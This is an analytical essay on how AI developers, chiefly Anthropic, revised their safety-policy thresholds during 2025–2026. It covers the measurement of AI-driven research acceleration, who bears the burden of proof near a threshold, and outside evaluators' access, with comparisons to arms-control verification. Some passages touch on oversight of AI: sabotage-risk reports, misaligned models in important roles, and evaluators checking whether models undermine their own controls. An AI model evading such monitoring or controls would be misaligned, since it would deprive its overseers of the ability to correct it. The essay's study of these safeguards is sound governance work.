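On 14 May 2025, eight days before that release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, a term it defined to include anyone, regardless of skill, who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard still required protection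 against other employees, who would find the weights harder to steal.

Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a technique for defeating the safeguards than from theft of the model's weights. It added that few employees could steal the weights, but this is only partly reassuring, because one thief who published them would give everyone an unguarded model.

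### What Anthropic stopped promising in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's central promise did not depend on what its competitors did. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not provide them or an equivalent interim measure, the company would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of comparable models until it met the security standard.

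Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. The two differ most on AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The 2025 policy required such a model to have, at least, security against theft by states. The 2026 policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that even leading states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, log and analyse its critical development work, test its models' alignment and safeguards, and publish the results.

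Anthropic gave three reasons when it announced the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available before such trials ended.

The other reasons were that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules, and that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". The company could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

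That candour has some value, and the new policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must say in the report when it considers the absolute risk from a model significant, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. The rewrite therefore replaced promises about safeguards with promises about disclosure, which may tell readers more about the danger but commit Anthropic to doing less about it.

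The rewrite also removed a threshold. In the 2025 policy, a model reached the lower of the two AI research levels if it could do the whole job of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that doing so required more subjective judgement than the company liked. The rewrite came two weeks later, and its remaining AI research thresholds concerned replacing or dramatically accelerating whole research teams.

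The lower threshold had required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Anthropic had also begun publishing reports on sabotage risk without waiting for a model to cross the threshold. The new Risk Reports continued that work, so the main loss was a definite point at which the duty to make such a case began.

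### Four wordings of one threshold

The threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research has had four main wordings since 2025. All involve a doubling of the pace of progress, but relative to different baselines.

Anthropic's 2025 policy used the average pace of progress from early 2018 to early 2024 as its baseline. Anthropic multiplied three estimates of annual improvement to get about 35-fold a year: 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and threefold from improvements after pretraining. Fitting two years of progress at that pace into one would mean a 1,225-fold improvement (35²), which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

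Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set the threshold at a model able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. In April, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that this meant progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. It also introduced the two current ways a model can cross the threshold, by replacing Anthropic's whole research staff or by doubling the pace of progress.

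Version 3.1 also changed the baseline, comparing the actual pace with the pace Anthropic would expect at the time without significant help from AI. Version 3.4, from July, kept that comparison but also required the pace to be double the fastest Anthropic had observed without such help, over at least three generations of models.

If effective compute would normally grow by a factor *g* in a year but actually grows by a factor *G*, the pace has risen by

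speed-up = ln *G* / ln *g*

In the policy's worked example, *g* is 9 and *G* is 81, so the speed-up is 2. These figures are illustrative and leave out improvements after pretraining, so although they are much lower than 35 and 1,000, they do not lower Anthropic's threshold. With the older threefold estimate for those improvements, they would be 27 and 729.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose chips become scarce and researchers run out of easy ideas, so that progress without AI would fall from 35-fold a year to sixfold, but AI tools bring it back up to 36-fold.

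| Wording | Baseline | Speed-up | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.2, May 2025 | 35-fold, the 2018–2024 average | 1.0 | No |
| Version 3.0, February 2026 | The same period | 1.0 | No, if "progress" means capabilities |
| Version 3.1, April 2026 | Sixfold, the pace expected without AI | 2.0 | Yes, if the trend could lead to further acceleration |
| Version 3.4, July 2026 | Sixfold, and also at least 35-fold, the fastest earlier pace | 2.0 and at most 1.0 | No |

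The April edit therefore made the threshold harder to cross in one way, by specifying that doubling researchers' output was not enough, and easier in another. Anthropic presented the edit as a clarification, but acknowledged in the policy's changelog that it included "some substantive changes".

In July Anthropic deliberately removed the result in the third row. It explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the pace may stay steady. For the same reason, it now requires that greater acceleration "seems likely", not just that the trend "could lead" to it. Outsiders can also check a past rate of progress more easily than an estimate of what the rate would have been without AI.

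This is a good argument about runaway progress, but the company in the example would still depend on AI for half its progress, on the formula's logarithmic scale. A separate threshold, for misaligned models in important roles, covers some of the danger from this dependence. The policy also suggests that earlier and more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible", but Anthropic had removed one such threshold, the entry-level one, in February.

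In a less visible change, uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold can no longer trigger safeguards by itself. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to apply the safeguards unless it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. The current threshold is met if Anthropic determines that one of the two routes applies. Zinner reports that in November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain".

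### When a rival is less careful

Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By 2025, the three leading American developers all had broader clauses about their competitors.

| Framework | What the developer may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Make its adoption of the framework's measures depend on whether others adopt similar ones | None as specific as OpenAI's |
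| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
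| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Proceed without meeting its industry-wide recommendations | Explain the decision in a Risk Report; the board and trust must approve if the argument relies heavily on rivals' risks |

OpenAI's clause was the most demanding, at least as written, because it limited how far the company could weaken its safeguards to match a careless rival. But its condition about overall risk is hard to apply, because once a rival's model is available, OpenAI could argue that almost any weakening of its own safeguards adds little to overall risk.

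Anthropic's current policy still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them.

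Neither of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safety. Anthropic says it may still pause then, but it has not promised to. The wording of the automated-research threshold therefore also affects when these promises can apply.

### Changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

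OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 with four levels of risk, from Low to Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI would release only models rated Medium or below with safeguards in place, and continue developing only those rated High or below. The April 2025 version kept only the High and Critical levels and tied them to required safeguards. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic danger and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research.

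The same version set two levels for AI that improves AI. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman AI researcher, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. That is a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's threshold is twofold. OpenAI's 2024 baseline has the same advantage as the fixed date in SALT II, because a later slowdown cannot change it. But a company that must wait several months to confirm such a pace could produce several generations of models in that time.

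Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The February revision recommended security levels for each threshold, but some measures work only if everyone adopts them, and it presented those as recommendations to the industry. Anthropic made a similar distinction a year later. In the September 2025 revision, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. It also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities. Both changes made the framework stricter, so not every revision in the industry has loosened commitments.

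### Refinement or retreat?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies' safety policies, took a sceptical view in his review of Anthropic's August report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the developer to modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He thinks developers should honour a threshold even when they believe a case shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons for an exception. He would allow some loosening, since a company that could never relax a rule would never adopt a strict one, but he wants a much higher bar for it, especially when a decision is pending.

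Mowshowitz also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous without technically crossing a threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions. Anthropic's conduct gives his view some support. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such a decision can be more cautious than any written rule, but a company can reverse it more easily.

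An outsider can assess a revision by asking whether it made the rule stricter, what the company knew at the time, who approved it, and whether the company still reports results under the old wording. The table covers the first two questions for Anthropic.

| Change | Effect | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped the sixfold margin | Looser | The day Anthropic disclosed that some tests had not been designed to show it |
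| Dropped the promise to define the next level's tests | Looser | Seven weeks before its first ASL-3 model |
| Excluded staff with access to weights | Looser | Eight days before that model |
| Removed the entry-level researcher threshold | Looser, with new reporting duties | Two weeks after saying it was getting harder to rule out |
| Let its trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter | Six weeks before Claude Mythos 5 |
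| Rewrote the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Mixed | Two weeks before Mythos 5 |
| Added the fastest earlier pace as a baseline | Looser | One week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report |

It is not always clear whether a revision tightens or loosens a threshold. Until May 2026, the threshold for novel weapons covered models that significantly helped expert teams to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new version is stricter in that it covers damage comparable to COVID-19's, but looser in that the model must substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists through the whole process. A model that greatly speeds up a team's work without replacing its specialist could cross the old threshold but not the new one. Mowshowitz considers the new scenario a reasonable main concern but worries about ignoring other scenarios.

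Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so almost any revision came shortly before some release or report. A revision's timing therefore suggests gaming mainly when the revised rule affects a result that the company is about to announce. This applies to the removal of the entry-level threshold. It also applies to the July edit, because the August report assessed models as of 15 July and METR later thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the edit openly, and the company declared in November that the harder version had been met.

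An outsider can learn less from a change's approval, because every change to the current policy goes through the same process. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP propose it, and the board approves it after consulting the company's trust. The chief executive and that officer also decide whether a Risk Report's assessment is adequate. When the United States and the Soviet Union clarified what counted as testing "in an ABM mode" in 1978, each needed the agreement of a rival that would lose from a self-serving definition, but a change to the RSP doesn't need approval from anyone with such opposing interests.

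The last test would be the most informative, and Anthropic already does something similar for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording, target date and outcome of each goal the company has completed or substantially changed, so readers can compare the result with the original goal. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of becoming, by January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its biological safeguards as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It reported success in October. When Anthropic changes a threshold, the RSP requires it to publish the change, but not to report how its latest models would have fared under the previous wording.

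## When a measurement falls near the line, who decides whether it has been crossed?

Someone has to apply a threshold to uncertain evidence, however carefully the developer words it. Anthropic does this itself for its automated-research threshold. During 2026, METR twice reviewed the company's reports on the subject and once made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. METR could publish its disagreements but could not overrule the company. Anthropic's final say mattered most from August, when its own figures came out just short of the doubling that the threshold requires.

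### A right answer, badly supported

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It based part of this argument on a survey of staff who used the model. METR reviewed the report in May and thought readers could learn little about the overall risk from the survey. Too few people had answered, the questions were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

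Sample size matters a good deal. Suppose 20 people answer and none thinks the model could do a researcher's job. Even if one in eight of all staff would have said it could, there is a 7 percent chance that none of the 20 would say so.

Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. This looks like carelessness rather than deceit, but one answer can matter in a small survey, and a no presumably helped the company's case. METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could take over the work completely.

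METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field. METR's tests are the better evidence, since a company that had automated its own research might not announce it. METR revised its review to account for corrections Anthropic planned to make. The revised version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion.

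So the risk was low, but Anthropic had not shown that it was. Opus 4.6 passes under a policy that depends only on whether a model is dangerous, but the February report fails under one that requires the developer to demonstrate that the model is safe.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

The August Risk Report covered models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said that its leading indicators, which it expects to move before finished models' scores do, pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

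METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied AI progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. At that pace, a year brings as much progress as 1.97 years used to, about 11 days short of a doubling. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

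Anthropic had some grounds for its wording, since "less than 2" is an honest best guess if the company believed its estimate of 1.97 was probably too high. But the public version left out the company's own view that the true figure might well be above 2. It is hard to see what a rival could have learned from that caveat, so the usual reason for secrecy is weak here.

In November METR said it was plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not. Both statements can be true, since a claim with a one in three chance of being true is plausible but probably false.

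The researchers also had to judge whether automation plausibly explained a substantial part of the doubling and whether greater acceleration seemed likely to follow, because the threshold requires both. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, although it believed AI had become a key reason the faster pace was continuing. Two people could therefore agree that the figure was 1.97, or even 2.1, and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

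### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's own estimate came from a study that ran from 12 August to 29 October. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they had performed.

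METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025.

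| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised it |
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Index scores, other modelling choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offered two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Only the first would have made Anthropic's acceleration look larger than it was.

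The overall judgement also draws on evidence beyond the index. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures from training, and forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Readers can therefore examine the argument for 1.9 but not the full argument for "about twice as fast".

### What the interval leaves out

The interval "1.5 to 2.8" covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, though a reader could easily take it as the range within which the true acceleration almost certainly lies. Several other choices affect the result, and collecting more scores of the same kind would not remove the errors they introduce, just as more seismograms could not correct a mistaken assumption about the rock under a test site.

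One choice is which models to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once METR added recent unreleased models. With public models alone, he says, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate. A single jump can look like acceleration even if the pace is the same before and after it. If an index normally rises 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 9, that year's gain is 1.9 times the usual amount. The newer models stayed on the steeper line, which made a lasting change more likely.

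Analysts also have to choose a scale for difficulty. Kilometres and kilotons have fixed sizes, but nobody can directly observe how much harder one benchmark question is than another. Analysts have to assume how difficulty is distributed, and if they place the hardest questions further apart, recent models seem to have advanced further. Different assumptions produced most of the spread from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so analysts can't use the data to choose between them.

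The ratio depends as much on the earlier pace of progress as on the recent one. Anthropic made relatively slow progress for part of the time before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster. METR divided the recent pace by the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy also requires a doubling of the *fastest* pace sustained without much help from AI. If that fastest pace was 20 percent above METR's average, a ratio of 1.9 becomes 1.9 / 1.2, or about 1.6, which is some way short of a doubling.

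Finally, the index measures performance on tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and METR is unsure how far gains on them carry over to open-ended work.

### How much of it was AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. This figure is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it. One researcher told METR that AI let people try far more ideas, because coding each one no longer took a day or two. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

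If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9 in the index estimate, it contributed 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. That would fall short if the policy required AI alone to double the pace, but the policy requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. The 80 percent guess could be far off without changing whether that condition is met.

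In informal polls on Slack, where employees voted with emoji, they said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This seems wildly inconsistent with progress that has only doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why it need not be. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms. If each normally supplies half of it and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

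rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so tripling the rate with no extra computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that doubling progress takes a four- to ninefold increase in labour at first, and perhaps tenfold now, because the easiest discoveries come first. The emoji polls are very weak evidence of anyone's real productivity, but they don't contradict METR's estimate.

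Cotra works at METR but took no part in this study and did not see the redacted evidence. From the public version, she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Her reading is reasonable if "about twice" counts as twice and the pace before October 2025 is a fair substitute for the fastest earlier pace. The threshold also requires that further acceleration seem likely, and there was some support for this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

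Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. According to Brinsa, he wrote on X that AI was speeding up the company's research but that the size of the effect was hard to determine. Within five days, the company declared the threshold met.

### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

Anthropic announced that decision in the documents for its stock-market listing. It filed the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it repeatedly. Zinner compared the passages about acceleration in the first three versions.

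| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

In the last of these versions, Anthropic also removed its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that sells shares in the United States can be liable to investors for misleading statements or omissions in its prospectus, which may help explain why the news appeared there first.

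That liability gave Anthropic a reason to disclose bad news, but investors may not have seen the determination as bad news, because a company that says its AI is rapidly improving its AI is describing a commercial advantage. The determination is therefore weaker evidence of candour than an admission that could only hurt the company, though it did expose Anthropic to demands that it keep the promises attached to the threshold.

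The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because they concern different things. The system card covers one model, which Anthropic said did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The pace of progress depends on a series of models, including ones that do not exist yet, and under the policy Anthropic can meet the threshold if it comes to "observe or expect" a doubling of that pace. A company can expect to reach double speed next spring even if no model it has today would justify saying that it already has.

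Counting expectations makes sense because measurements can lag behind progress. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, because benchmark scores show the results of research done months earlier. Suppose the pace of progress doubled six months ago and the company measures its average over the past year. Half of that year was at the old pace, so the average is only 1.5 times the old pace and will take another six months to reach double. If the models produced in that time speed up research further, the average will never quite catch up with the current pace.

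Expectations are much harder for outsiders to check, though. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The evidence that METR could not publish also included forecasts for future models. Anthropic used its forecast to declare a threshold met earlier than its observations alone would have justified. Another developer could as easily use an unpublished forecast to dismiss a high measurement as a temporary jump.

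### Who has to prove what?

METR and Anthropic nearly agreed on the number in August. Whether a number like 1.97 counts as a crossing depends on the rule for handling uncertainty, and the choice of rule can matter more than the measurement. The table applies four possible rules to METR's index estimate of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8).

| Rule | Verdict on 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Estimate at which the duty begins |
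|---|---|---|
| Crossed only if the whole interval is above 2 | Not crossed | About 2.5 |
| Crossed if the best estimate is at least 2 | Not crossed | 2 |
| Treated as crossed unless the whole interval is below 2 | Crossed | About 1.4 |
| Safeguards begin at a best estimate of 1.5, as a safety margin | Safeguards begin | 1.5 |

The right-hand column assumes that the interval keeps the same proportions as the estimate changes. Under the third rule, the whole interval has to be below two. The top of METR's interval is 2.8 / 1.9, or 1.47, times the estimate, so the estimate has to be below 2 / 1.47, or about 1.36. Moving the burden of proof from those who say the line has been crossed to those who say it hasn't therefore lowers the practical threshold from about 2.5 to 1.4, even though its definition stays the same.

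Anthropic has moved the burden the other way. Its 2025 policy resembled the third rule. Its current policy doesn't specify how confident the company must be before it determines that the threshold is met, so the policy is consistent with any of the first three rules.

Which rule is best depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that the line has been crossed, *M* the cost of missing a real crossing and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Treating the line as crossed is the cheaper mistake to risk when

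*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm and a missed crossing are equally bad, the company should act once a crossing is more likely than not. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad, the company should act once the chance of a crossing reaches 10 percent. METR's published interval, taken at face value, implies a roughly 40 to 55 percent chance that the index was rising at more than twice its earlier rate, depending on how one handles the interval's lopsided shape. Even at 40 percent, Anthropic should have treated a doubling as real unless a false alarm would be more than two-thirds as bad as a miss.

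A false alarm would probably do less harm than a missed crossing. At Anthropic, a false alarm mainly means security work, monitoring and reporting that the company says it wants to do anyway. After a missed crossing, AI takes over more of the research while people become less able to follow what it is doing, and each new generation of models leaves less time to notice the mistake. This is a reason to make the developer prove that its models are still below the line.

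The argument is weaker where a crossing would oblige a company to stop development. A false alarm could then cost billions of dollars and let a less careful rival take the lead. A company that expects frequent false alarms also has reason to set its thresholds higher, or to promise to do less when it reaches them. A developer could reduce these problems by requiring only lighter steps, such as extra measurement and outside review, when the evidence of a crossing is weak, and requiring a pause only when it is stronger.

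The burden of proving a breach belongs on the accuser, as it did when American officials charged the Soviet Union with exceeding the test limit. A one in three chance that Anthropic had crossed its threshold in July would justify extra precautions, but not an accusation that the company had broken its word.

How a company reports a near miss therefore matters more. A company with an estimate of 1.97 should publish the figure and its interval, list the modelling choices that the interval leaves out, and say whether it thinks the estimate is more likely to be too high or too low. It should state separately whether it is treating the threshold as met and how much doubt it was willing to accept. Anthropic could have written in August that progress had roughly doubled, that it thought the true figure was probably a little below two but might be above it, and that it was not yet treating the threshold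 as met. Readers could then have disputed the decision without first having to find out how close the measurement was.

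## What must an outside inspector see, and what may stay secret?

Anthropic could have published its estimate of 1.97 without revealing much, but the data behind it might have shown a rival which research methods work. States have the same problem with weapons inspections. An inspector who searches a base for banned missiles also learns where the permitted ones are and how well the garrison guards them, which would help an attacker.

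The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the national-security site War on the Rocks. Let *m* be the least access that would convince one government that the other is complying, and *s* the most access the other can grant without exposing its weaknesses. They can reach a verifiable agreement only if

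*m* ≤ *s*

If *m* is larger, the two governments may fail to agree on a limit even when both prefer one to an arms race. Each may then see the other's refusal as bad faith, even if both are sincere.

The fear that inspections will expose secrets is reasonable. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. The reports came weeks after American and British aircraft bombed the country.

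The gap between *m* and *s* depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. Satellites can count silos, which are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to enter the plant, where the owner may also have valuable commercial processes.

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. Suppose there were 50 such tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose among them at random. The chance of finding the test would be 6 percent with three inspections and 14 percent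 with seven. If ten of the 50 were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 50 percent with three inspections and 81 percent with seven.

The difference therefore mattered, but no one could calculate which risk was acceptable. Daley calls each number a political judgement. The talks also stalled over other points, and the treaty the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests, for which inspectors would have needed access.

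### Three ways to show less

A missile on a test flight radios measurements such as its acceleration to its designers. An opponent who intercepts this telemetry can work out the missile's throw-weight. SALT II prohibited encryption only where it impeded verification, and the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about when it did. START I largely ended that argument in 1991. With limited exceptions, it banned encrypting telemetry and required the parties to exchange recordings of it, along with the information needed to interpret them. Each side learned more about how the other's missiles performed, but the recordings did not show where those missiles would be in a war.

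START I also let inspectors check, up to ten times a year, how many warheads a missile carried. The inspectors chose the missile, and the host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count the objects without studying their design. This worked only if the covers fit closely. In 2005 the US State Department complained that Russian covers had sometimes prevented inspectors from confirming that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it.

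Scientists found a third way outside the official talks. During negotiations on a complete test ban in 1979, the United States proposed a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The Soviet Union accepted a few months later, but after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, Washington restricted technology exports and decided it could not supply the equipment. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and the two organizations installed three temporary stations around the test site in Kazakhstan.

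A seismometer near a test site reveals very little about a bomb's design, but it can record waves that fade before they reach distant stations. Some of these waves travel through the Earth's crust and give a separate estimate of yield. According to van der Vink and Paine, members of Congress proposed in July 1987 that the US Geological Survey continue the work with 12 stations. The Soviet government seemed willing, but the White House refused, while criticising seismologists for having no data from Soviet territory. In June 1988 the administration told Congress that such stations would serve "no practical purpose".

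Paine worked for the environmental group, so he had an interest in presenting its project as a success. But the stations did lead to a larger joint programme, which a consortium of American universities and the Geological Survey set up with the Soviet Academy in April 1988. By 1993 it had 11 stations running in the former Soviet Union, and a comparable number in the United States were sending data to Russia. The private agreement had shown that Moscow would accept foreign instruments on its territory when the two governments had not agreed on any.

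### Inside the AI companies

So far, AI companies have let in small teams of outsiders on terms that each company negotiates. In a pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies could not block METR's public report, but any of them could have dropped out before approving the use of its confidential information, without the public knowing.

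METR acknowledges that it offered the silent exit partly to keep good relations with the companies, and that it contested few redactions for the same reason. It also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but an evaluator that needs companies to invite it back has a reason to soften its criticism.

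Anthropic's terms of October 2026 go further. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to a Ukrainian news article (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. It gave up the right to veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what Anthropic removed.

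The last right is valuable because it lets readers judge how much they are missing. Without such a right, METR could not have told readers in November that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence on acceleration.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give evaluators employee-level access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models try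 to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them.

According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate pledge by companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

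| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | What the developer can do | What the evaluator can say about limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company pilot, early 2026 | Internal models and confidential answers | Withdraw silently; redact or anonymise its own information | Redactions that METR judges highly relevant |
| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Veto or redact | Whether Anthropic made redactions |
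| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what the company's own risk staff see | Redact in preset categories | Whether redactions were justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Material within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information; ask for delays | The conditions and limits of its work |

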